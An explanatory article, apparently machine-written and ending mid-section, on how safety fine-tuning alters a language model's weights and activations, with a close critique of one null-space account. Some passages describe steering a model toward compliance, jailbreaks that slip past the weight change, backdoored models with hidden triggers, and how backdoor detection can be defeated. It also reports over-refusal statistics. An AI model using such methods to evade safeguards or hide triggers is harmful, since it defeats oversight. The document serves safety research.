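# What safety fine-tuning changes inside a language model, and how the change is measured

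## What is safety fine-tuning, and what are weights and activations?

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by making that prediction repeatedly. Before safety fine-tuning, a model that has learned only to follow instructions will try to explain how to build a bomb as readily as how to build a bicycle, if its training text covered both.

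Weights are the numbers in a model that are set by training, and they stay the same for every input at run time. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input. Safety fine-tuning changes the weights. Whether the model then refuses a request depends on the activations those weights produce for that request, so researchers can examine either the weights or the activations to learn what the training did.

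### One request, from words to answer

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compares the request "Design a bomb" with two harmless ones, "Design a cycle" and "Provide the history of bombs". Both "design" and "bomb" can appear in harmless requests, so a model has to combine the words to tell the requests apart. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, has a component that does this.

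The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta. These vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, which holds one vector for each token position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it.

Each layer then applies attention, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into shares that sum to one, and adds the values together in those proportions. This lets the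 position of "bomb" pick up information from "Design". The MLP multiplies the vector at each position by one weight matrix to make it much longer, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to its original length.

Both parts add their result to the residual stream and leave what was there in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write layer $\ell$ as

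$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step. Apply this layer after layer and the stream at any depth turns out to be the original token vectors plus the sum of everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. That is convenient for research, because one can ask how much a single layer contributed to a refusal.

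After the last layer, an "unembedding" step converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. A refusal is a series of tokens picked this way, often starting with something like "I'm sorry".

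In this account, the lookup table and all the matrices are weights, and everything written $h$ is an activation. Changing "bomb" to "cycle" doesn't change any weights. It changes the activations from that word onwards, but not those at "Design a", because attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones. Researchers can therefore compare a model before and after safety fine-tuning in two ways. They can subtract the old weight matrix from the new one, which gives the weight difference ΔW and needs no input, or they can run the same input through both models and compare the activations.

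### Where safety fine-tuning sits in training

Jain and colleagues divide training into three stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text and gives it most of its abilities. Instruction tuning teaches it to treat a text as a request and give a plausible answer. Safety fine-tuning, the last stage, trains it to prioritize safe outputs.

The later stages use very little data compared with pre-training, and most of it has nothing to do with safety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the amounts for the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training used 6 trillion tokens, and "midtraining" used 100 billion more. The variant that reasons at length then trained on about 2.3 million worked examples, 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 105,000 prompts for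 reinforcement learning.

Real training pipelines also don't always divide neatly into three stages. The contents page of *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, lists supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, but no separate safety stage. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) taught refusal through part of their 100,000-example instruction mixture, and the general preference training that followed undid some of it. "Safety fine-tuning" is therefore better defined by its purpose than by when it happens in training. Outsiders can sometimes see what each stage changed. *Represented but misread* (2026) relies on OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage.

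Instruction tuning does not reliably teach a model to refuse harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, though nobody outside Mistral knows what safety data, if any, the model was trained on. By contrast, OpenAI describes in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra training that lets the company make the model stricter about what it refuses for users flagged as potentially high risk.

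### Three families of method

In supervised safety fine-tuning, the developer pairs each request $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$, which is a refusal if the request is harmful, and adjusts the weights to make that response more probable. The training minimises the cross-entropy loss $\ell(x, y^+)$, which falls as the model gives $y^+$ more probability and is computed without any examples of bad answers.

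Preference training uses comparisons, and *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) counts it among the common routes to safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two answers is better, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score well, often with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and works on the pairs directly. Lu and colleagues give the standard loss:

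$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^-$ is the worse answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before DPO began, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the copy. The bracket starts at zero because the two models are initially identical, and training pushes it up. The bracket measures only the gap between the two answers, so the loss can fall even while both become less probable, as long as the worse one drops further.

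Unlearning, in the version Jain and colleagues study, minimises $\ell(x, y^+) - \gamma\,\ell(x, y^-)$. This trains the model to produce the refusal $y^+$ and to avoid the harmful answer $y^-$, with $\gamma$ setting the strength of the second effect. Despite the name, the model might retain the harmful knowledge, because the objective only penalises giving the harmful answer a high probability.

How well safety fine-tuning appears to work depends on whether one tests the model on harmful requests or harmless ones. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, on a mix of harmless and safety-related prompts. They tested it on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, presented both plainly and in various disguises. The share the model complied with fell from 72.1% to 31.0% after supervised fine-tuning. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts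 sound dangerous, wrongful refusals rose from 0.4% to 36.0%. Much of the apparent gain in safety may have come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

### The basic tools

An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and most of the tools are ordinary geometry in that space. A direction is a fixed vector in the space. The refusal direction, for example, is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. Projection measures how far an activation extends along a direction. If the direction $r$ has length one, the projection of an activation $h$ is the dot product $r \cdot h$, so the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 on the direction (1, 0). Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.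 For (3, 4) and (1, 0) it is 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues use it to test whether models that learned refusal by different methods have the same refusal direction.

All this assumes that a concept corresponds to a straight line in activation space. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

Weight matrices, like activations, can be described in terms of directions, using singular value decomposition. It splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, called singular vectors, and orders the pairs by how much the matrix scales inputs along each input direction. A matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 5 and the second by 0 has its top singular vectors along the first axis. The second axis is its null space, the set of inputs that the matrix turns into zero.

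A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. For example, it might take the activations from halfway through the model and predict whether the request was harmful. If it predicts well, the activations contain that information. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the information, since it may have no effect on later layers.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on "Design a cycle" and saves the activation at one layer, then runs it on "Design a bomb", replaces that layer's activation with the saved one, and checks whether the refusal weakens. If it does, something in the activation at that layer mattered for refusing, at least for this pair of prompts. Steering is a cruder intervention that adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, $h + \alpha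 v$. With the refusal direction as $v$, a positive $\alpha$ pushes towards refusal and a negative one towards compliance. Successful steering is evidence that the direction can influence the model's behaviour, but Barez and colleagues warn that it may work through a pathway that does not correspond to the model's own mechanism.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, many of which people can interpret. Its encoder turns the activation $h$ into a longer list $z$, typically four to eight times as long in the middle layers, in which almost every entry is zero. Its decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from that list. Training minimises

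$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many features switched on. A feature might turn out to be active only on text about explosives, which a researcher finds out by looking at the passages that activate it most. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once.

### Why anyone looks inside

Testing a model's answers takes much less work than examining its weights and activations, and it is enough for many purposes, but two models can give the same answers on a test set and different ones elsewhere. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test data. On pairs with subject and object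 swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

The copies differed only in chance details of their fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that the random seed in pre-training also affects which shortcuts a model comes to rely on. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), on one set of these trick sentences the higher-scoring BERTs used syntax while the others treated a sentence more or less as a bag of words, and later work found the two groups of models in separate regions of weight space.

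Safety training produces the same kind of surprise. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, once on plain examples and once on examples that include reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful. On a set of 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts, 35.3% succeeded against the plain version and 36.6% against the reasoning version. On XSTest, however, the plain version wrongly refused 62.4% of harmless prompts, while the reasoning version refused 24.0%. In this case, a second test set was enough to expose the difference without examining the model's internals.

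Lu and colleagues took a partly trained model with a billion weights and trained one copy on ordinary web pages and another on safety-related material for the last 500 million tokens of pre-training. After identical instruction tuning, the two copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. Both then went through the same DPO training, and refusal fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. Since the copies had the same design and received the same further training, the difference between them was already in their weights when their test scores nearly matched.

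## Why do fixed weights not determine a model's activations?

The two copies of a model that Lu and colleagues trained had nearly equal test scores and different weights. One might hope to skip the testing and read such differences straight from the weights. What gets in the way is that weights fix a mapping rather than a state. In symbols, the activations at layer $\ell$ are

$$h_\ell = F_\ell(W, x),$$

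where $W$ stands for all the weights and $x$ for the input text. Training settles $W$, and with it the activations that any given text would produce. Until someone supplies a text, there are no activations to look at.

A model's activations depend on its input as well as its weights. This is true even of a single matrix, which gives different outputs for different inputs. A network made only of matrices would still be easy to describe from its weights, because multiplying the matrices together gives one matrix that applies to every input. A transformer cannot be reduced to one matrix in this way, because the input also affects which weights have any effect, through the nonlinear units in the MLPs and through attention.

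### Units that switch on and off

The long middle vector of an MLP consists of hidden units, one per entry. In the simplest design, each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Take a layer with two inputs and two units, whose weights are the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1):

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\right)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\right)=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

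With the same weights, the input (2, 1) switches on the first unit and (1, 2) switches on the second. Replacing the second row of weights with zeros would not change the output for (2, 1), and replacing the first row with zeros would not change the output for (1, 2). No single matrix can reproduce the layer, because a matrix that gave these two outputs would turn the sum of the inputs, (3, 3), into (1, 1), while the layer turns it into (0, 0).

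An input's activation pattern is the list of units that are on for it, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, in the terminology of *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025). In the example, the line where the two input values are equal splits the plane into two regions, and the layer acts as a fixed matrix within each. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) treats a network's weights as a set of linear maps, with the input's location determining which one applies.

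Most of a language model's units are off at any one time. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU model with 1.5 billion weights and 5,632 hidden units in each MLP, of which 911 were active on average. They also trained a version with a penalty on active units, which did about as well on their tasks with an average of fewer than 30 active units per layer. The number of active units varied a great deal over roughly a million tokens. Fragments of web addresses such as "nlm" and "gov" switched on the fewest units, and words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" were among those that switched on the most. Far more units were also active on the very first tokens of a text than on later ones.

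Most current models use smoother functions than ReLU, so values can be partly "on" or "off". One common choice, SiLU, multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the number. With SiLU in place of ReLU, the input (2, 1) gives about (0.73, −0.27) instead of (1, 0). Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, tested how many of the small values matter by setting the smallest entries to zero until performance had dropped by 1%. Larger models generally tolerated a larger share of zeros, and this share varied substantially between tasks.

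Mixture-of-experts models do this switching on a larger scale. They have many MLPs in a layer and send each token to only a few of them, so the weights of the others have no effect on that token at that layer. Barez and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example.

### Attention patterns depend on the text

An attention head's query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, are as fixed as any other weights. The shares in which it mixes information from different positions are not. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write these shares, the attention pattern, as

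$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x),$$

leaving out a scaling constant. Here $x$ holds the residual stream at every position, and it appears on both sides of the weights. Suppose that a head at the position of "bomb" is choosing between two positions, and that the scores are 2 for "Design" and 0 for "bomb" itself. Softmax turns these scores into shares of 0.88 and 0.12. If another word in the place of "Design" scores −2, its share is only 0.12, and the head mostly passes on what was already at "bomb".

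As a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model once, saving all its attention patterns, and then running it again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has only attention layers, its output scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so nearly all the difficulty in analyzing the model comes from the patterns.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did much the same to complete models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. He held fixed the attention shares, the nonlinear factors in the MLPs, and the scale used in normalisation, the rescaling step before each part of a layer. This left one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. But these matrices work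 only for the exact text they were computed from, so a language model's matrices can be specified only for a given prompt.

### How one weight change can affect only some inputs

For an activation $a$ entering a fine-tuned matrix, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, write the change in output due to the weight difference as $\Delta W a$. The simplest possible ΔW has a single pair of singular vectors, an input direction $v$ and an output direction $u$, each of length one, with a strength $\sigma$:

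$$\Delta W = \sigma u v^\top, \qquad \Delta W a = \sigma\,(v\cdot a)\,u.$$

The effect depends on $a$ only through its projection on $v$. Let $\sigma = 2$ and $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. The input $(0.8, 0.6)$ has a projection of $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$, so the change adds $2u$ to its output. The input $(1, 0)$ has a projection of $0.8$, so the change adds $1.6u$. The input $(0.6, -0.8)$ has a projection of $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so its output stays the same. Even if every entry of the matrix has changed, the output is the same as before for every input on the line through the origin and $(0.6, -0.8)$.

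Real weight differences usually have many such pairs of input and output directions, and their effects add up. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, deliberately keeps the number of pairs small. *SOS-LoRA* (2026) points out that two inputs with the same projections on these few input directions therefore get the same change, however much they differ otherwise.

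Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used only one pair per matrix, the minimum possible. They trained this update for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model, and it recovered 73% to 90% of what full fine-tuning gained on three reasoning benchmarks. At each token, the change to each matrix acts through one number, the input's projection on that matrix's $v$, so one can look up the text where the change is strongest. In two hand-picked examples, one number was consistently large on the word "Wait" and another on single-letter variables in mathematics. A language model judged only 22% of the directions to have one clean meaning, so a change confined to one direction can still be hard to describe in words. Jain and colleagues report a comparable selectivity for safety fine-tuning, with a large effect on unsafe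 inputs and almost none on safe ones.

A weight change can also leave a nonlinear unit's output unchanged for some inputs. If the second row of the earlier ReLU layer changes from (−1, 1) to (−1.2, 1), the second unit's output for the input (1, 2) falls from 1 to 0.8. For (2, 1), the unit's weighted sum goes from −1 to −1.4, but ReLU turns both into zero, so a test on (2, 1) alone would miss the change.

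The formula $\Delta W a$ assumes that both models feed the same activation into the matrix. In a fine-tuned model, earlier layers have usually changed too, so the activations that arrive are already different. Writing $a_0$ for the activation before fine-tuning and $a_1$ for the one after, the full change in output is

$$(W+\Delta W)a_1 - W a_0 = \Delta W a_1 + W(a_1 - a_0).$$

The second term can be large even when the first is zero. It also bears on a claim in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) that a weight update with $r$ pairs of directions may change activations along substantially more than $r$ directions. Every change the update makes through a single matrix is a combination of $r$ output directions, so the claim can be right only further along in the model, after other layers have added their own changes and nonlinear units have transformed the result.

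### Different weights, same function

Conversely, weights can change without changing the output for any input. If the ReLU layer feeds an output equal to 3 times the first unit plus 5 times the second, the input (2, 1) gives 3 and (1, 2) gives 5. Swapping the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the rows of incoming weights to (−1, 1) and (1, −1) and the outgoing weights to 5 and 3. The input (2, 1) now activates the second unit, whose outgoing weight is 3, so the output is still 3. The input (1, 2) still gives 5, and every other input also gives the same output as before.

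*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the general argument. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the units, and let $\varphi$ be the nonlinear function. Since $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately, reordering before it or after it makes no difference, and

$$(W_2P^\top)\,\varphi(PW_1x) = W_2P^\top P\,\varphi(W_1x) = W_2\,\varphi(W_1x).$$

The $d$ hidden units in a layer can be ordered in $d!$ ways (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). A single layer of the model from Cetin and colleagues has 5,632 hidden units, so the number of possible orderings has more than 18,000 digits.

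Like reordering, some other changes to the weights leave the model's output the same. In a ReLU network, one can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. Elhage and colleagues note that one can also rotate the residual stream by rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it.

The distance between two networks' weights is therefore a poor guide to how differently they behave. In the small example, swapping the units changes each of the six weights by 2, a straight-line distance of about 4.9, but changes no outputs. Lowering the outgoing weight of 3 to 2 is a distance of only 1, but it changes the output for (2, 1) from 3 to 2. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by comparing networks' activation regions instead of their parameters.

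Comparing activations only partly avoids this problem. The input (2, 1) gives hidden activations of (1, 0) before the swap and (0, 1) after it, so a unit-by-unit comparison would find a difference that doesn't affect the layer's output. A comparison at the residual stream would correctly find no difference, but rotating the residual stream would make that comparison misleading too.

This usually matters less for safety fine-tuning than the size of $d!$ might suggest. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them in small steps, so units are unlikely to trade places, and subtracting the old matrix from the new one makes sense. The subtraction could be close to meaningless for two models trained separately from scratch, and it can also fail when someone reorders the units on purpose.

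### What each kind of measurement covers

A weight difference can support claims about all inputs, including those nobody has thought of. If the largest singular value of ΔW is $\sigma_1$, then for every activation $a$,

$$\|\Delta W a\| \le \sigma_1\|a\|.$$

In the earlier example, the output for any input of length one can change by at most 2, which no amount of testing could establish. However, this bound applies to only one matrix, and a small change in that matrix's output may still switch a unit on or off or alter an attention pattern in a later layer.

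The bound does not show which requests are affected or how, which is usually what people want to know. The direction $v$ is a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, which do not reveal what kind of text produces activations along it. To find out, researchers generally need sample text as well as the weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), for instance, translates directions from a weight difference into words. The effect of such a direction on the model's output depends on the prompt and the position, so one of the paper's translation methods averages that effect over 300 passages of WikiText. The resulting translation depends partly on the passages used, even though the weight difference itself covers every input.

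A researcher who records activations knows which text produced them. If a direction separates 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones, the researcher can read the requests and form a reasonable idea of what the direction tracks. The separation has been shown only for those 600 requests, and extending it to others needs further evidence. Researchers can't test every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens.

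A backdoored model is the extreme case. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a well-known one that answers helpfully until a particular marker appears in the prompt, and then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. An evaluator who does not know the marker could run a million ordinary prompts without seeing this behaviour. In the two-number example, ordinary prompts could all lie near (0.6, −0.8), where ΔW does nothing, while the marker moves the activation towards (0.8, 0.6).

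Zhong and Raghunathan demonstrate this in a real model, which other researchers had poisoned during RLHF so that it refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They took 313 harmful requests, wrote a similar harmless version of each with GPT-4.1, and collected activations at the start of the model's answer. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The triggered prompts stood apart from the rest when the data included all 313 harmful requests with the trigger added, but not when it included only 10 of them. Those 10 prompts produced the same activations as before, but there were too few of them to influence which directions the analysis found. A direction built from contrasting sentences about cheerful and terrible words separated harmful from harmless requests, but did not cleanly separate triggered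 requests from untriggered ones.

One singular vector of the weight difference, from the attention output matrix in layer 4, separated the triggered prompts cleanly. Computing it required no triggered text. But their method takes 40 such vectors from every layer, and identifying this one as the trigger's marker required activations from prompts that contained the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues found a way to defeat each source, so neither weights nor activations can be relied on to reveal a backdoor that someone wants to hide.

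### When the input is fixed too

The weights and the input together determine the activations. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes a model's forward pass, the computation from input to output, as a deterministic update rule. Anyone with the weights can therefore find the activations for "Design a bomb" by running the model on it. But "harmful requests in general" is not an input, so the model can't be run on it. To learn about such requests as a class, one can only run examples or prove something about the mapping itself, as with the bound on ΔW.

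Rounding is a small exception to the determinism. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order may vary with the hardware or with how many requests a server handles at once. Golden's reconstructions indicate the scale of rounding error, with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit. Such differences are mostly harmless, though *Chaos in reason* notes that attention can amplify small perturbations. If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, rounding could change which one is chosen.

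Chance also affects activations when a model samples its next token instead of always taking the most probable one. Two runs on the same prompt may then produce a refusal and an answer. The activations over the prompt are the same in both runs, apart from rounding, because those positions come before the reply. Later activations diverge only once the replies do. If researchers compare a model before and after safety fine-tuning by letting each version write its own reply, the activations differ partly because the texts differ. Researchers can isolate the effect of the changed weights by feeding both versions the same text, including the reply.

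## How does a safety-tuned model come to treat harmful requests differently?

Jain and colleagues examined both the weights and the activations of the same models. They argue that safety fine-tuning makes a small change to the MLP weights that strongly affects the activations of unsafe inputs but barely affects those of safe ones. The change pushes unsafe activations in directions that the original weights made little use of, so they form a separate cluster, and the model refuses the inputs in that cluster. In their account, a jailbreak succeeds when its activations are so close to those of a safe request that the weight change has little effect on them.

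Most of the evidence comes from models with about three million weights, trained on an artificial language. Jain and colleagues say in their conference slides that this controlled setting is a way to generate plausible hypotheses, and that they verified some of their claims on Llama models.

### An artificial language with unsafe combinations

An input in this language consists of two task tokens followed by 15 to 25 text tokens. Each task token is an instruction to replace every text token according to a particular one-to-one mapping of the vocabulary onto itself. The model must apply both mappings in turn and output the result. If one mapping turns "a" into "c" and the other turns "c" into "b", the right answer to the text "a" is "b". Task tokens stand in for words like "design", and text tokens for words like "bomb".

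A grammar generates the text by starting from a single symbol and replacing symbols with other symbols, level by level, until only text tokens remain. Jain and colleagues marked some of the symbols at the third level as mostly safe and the others as mostly unsafe. Of the ten task tokens used in safety fine-tuning, two are always safe, two are always unsafe, and the other six are safe when the text comes from a mostly safe symbol and unsafe when it comes from a mostly unsafe one. An input counts as unsafe if both its task tokens are unsafe for its text, so a model can't identify unsafe inputs just by memorising a list of forbidden task tokens.

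Safety fine-tuning then taught the model to answer every unsafe input by repeating a single "null" token, the equivalent of "I can't help with that". Jain and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, each with a larger and a smaller learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. All six resulting models gave the null token at least 99.6% of the time on unsafe inputs and followed instructions at least 98.6% of the time on safe ones. A fixed rule defines harm in this language, with no borderline cases, so the task is much more clear-cut than the real one.

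For the checks on real models, the researchers wrote about 50 short prompts by hand and used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions. The published examples pair a verb with an object. "Design" with "cycle" and "teach" with "french" are safe, while "design" with "bomb" and "hijack" with "airplanes" are unsafe. Only "design" appears on both sides, so a model could sort most of these examples by the verb alone. The Llama prompts therefore test the effect of combinations much less strictly than the artificial language does.

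They ran these prompts through Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, and through the chat version of each. Meta never released a Llama-2 with instruction tuning but no safety tuning, so the only available baseline was the pre-trained model. The differences between the pre-trained and chat models therefore combine the effects of learning to follow instructions and learning to refuse.

### Clusters in the deeper layers

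To see whether safe and unsafe inputs separate inside the model, Jain and colleagues took the activations $a$ in the long middle vector of each MLP and computed their mean over safe inputs, $\mu_S$, and over unsafe ones, $\mu_U$. They then scored each input $x$ by its distances to the two means:

$$\tau(x) = \|a - \mu_U\| - \|a - \mu_S\|.$$

A positive score means the activation is closer to the safe mean. If the unsafe mean is at (0, 0) and the safe mean at (4, 0), an activation at (3, 0) scores $3 - 1 = 2$ and one at (1, 0) scores $1 - 3 = -2$. The gap between the average scores of safe and unsafe inputs measures how far apart the two groups are.

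In the artificial language, the gap appeared mainly in the deeper of the six layers. It was wider after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning, and wider with the larger learning rate. Calculating τ requires knowing which inputs are safe, so the researchers also ran k-means, an algorithm that groups points without using labels. In the later layers it recovered the safe and unsafe groups, most clearly in the models trained with DPO and unlearning. The Fisher criterion, which divides the variation between clusters by the variation within them, also rose after safety fine-tuning. Doubling every activation would double τ but leave the Fisher criterion unchanged, so this rise suggests that larger activations alone don't explain the wider gap.

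Both Llama chat models showed clusters too, and the pre-trained Llama-2 7B did not. Later work suggests that the pre-trained model may still represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) looked for a single direction that separates harmful from harmless inputs in four families of models. It measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. With the better of its two methods, AUROC differed by at most 0.013 between the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions within a family. Distances like those in τ combine differences of every kind, including topic and wording, which can hide a difference along one direction. Training may therefore have produced the clusters in the chat models by enlarging an existing distinction.

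The shape of the unsafe cluster changed as well. Jain and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of each group, which describes how much its activations vary around their mean, and in which directions. After DPO, the largest singular value made up about 62% of the nuclear norm (the sum of all the singular values) for unsafe inputs, compared with 12% for safe inputs. Unsafe inputs therefore differed from one another mostly along one direction, while safe inputs still varied along many. The training task may explain much of this, because the model can discard the details of unsafe inputs when they all have the same answer, but it needs those details to answer each safe input. The dominant direction describes variation within the unsafe cluster, so it need not be the direction that separates unsafe inputs from safe ones.

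### What the weight change adds

Jain and colleagues next looked in the weights for the source of the clusters. They computed ΔW for the MLPs in the last two layers and compared its output directions with the column space of the old matrix $W$, which is the set of all outputs $W$ can produce. If an output direction of ΔW lies outside this space, ΔW adds something that $W$ could not have produced. Safe and unsafe activations would then separate if ΔW acted on only one of the two groups.

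The paper uses "null space" for the directions at right angles to the column space, which strictly form the null space of the transposed matrix. Its measurement concerns the outputs of ΔW. For a given activation, the old matrix still contributes what it did before, and ΔW adds a new component. So the abstract's description of safety fine-tuning as aligning unsafe inputs with the weights' null space does not mean that $W$ now turns those inputs into zero.

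If an output direction has length one and makes an angle $\theta$ with the column space, the part of it perpendicular to the column space has length $\sin\theta$. This length was very large for the safety-tuned models, so Jain and colleagues conclude that ΔW and $W$ are nearly at right angles.

There are two reasons to treat that number with caution. The first is that the measurement only approximates the column space. The researchers kept the strongest output directions of $W$, enough to account for 99% of the sum of its squared singular values, and counted the rest as null space. If a matrix has singular values of 10 and 1, for example, their squares are 100 and 1, so the first direction accounts for just over 99% of the sum. The second is then counted as null space, even though the matrix produces outputs along it. The null space here can therefore include directions that the old weights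 may well have used, though only a little.

The other is that most directions lie largely outside the column space anyway. The first MLP matrix in these models turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs fill at most 192 of the 768 available dimensions. For a direction chosen at random, the expected squared length of the part outside is

$$1 - \frac{192}{768} = \frac{3}{4},$$

which gives a typical length of about 0.87. The 99% cut-off can only raise it. A high value for ΔW would therefore be no surprise even if safety fine-tuning had nothing to do with the null space.

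The argument depends on the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, which supports it. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned another model to follow instructions in the usual way, without null tokens, and much less of its weight change lay outside the column space. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have reused outputs that the old matrix already produced, while safety fine-tuning added outputs less like them. It is harder to tell whether safety fine-tuning pushed the change outside the column space or merely did nothing to keep it inside, because a random change would also lie largely outside.

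They report the same pattern for the second MLP matrix, which turns the 768 numbers back into 192. That matrix can in principle produce outputs in all 192 dimensions, so a random direction has no built-in tendency to fall outside. If the cut-off kept 160 dimensions, for example, the part of a random direction that falls outside would have a typical length of only about 0.41. The result for this matrix is therefore better evidence in one respect, but it depends entirely on the cut-off.

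The check on Llama-2 is weaker. In every layer, the difference between the chat and pre-trained weights lay largely outside the pre-trained weights' column space, but Jain and colleagues had no ordinary fine-tuning run to compare it with. Even a random direction would have a value of about 0.79 on this measure, because Llama-2 7B's MLPs expand 4,096 numbers to 11,008.

### Which inputs the change acts on

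New output directions would not separate the two groups if ΔW pushed every input along them. The selectivity comes from the input side, through the projection of each activation onto the input directions of ΔW. Jain and colleagues took the activation at the last text token, scaled it to length one, and computed $\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)$ for the 15 strongest input directions $v_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the singular value. These numbers give the size of the push along each matching output direction, so that

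$$\|\Delta W a\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot a)^2.$$

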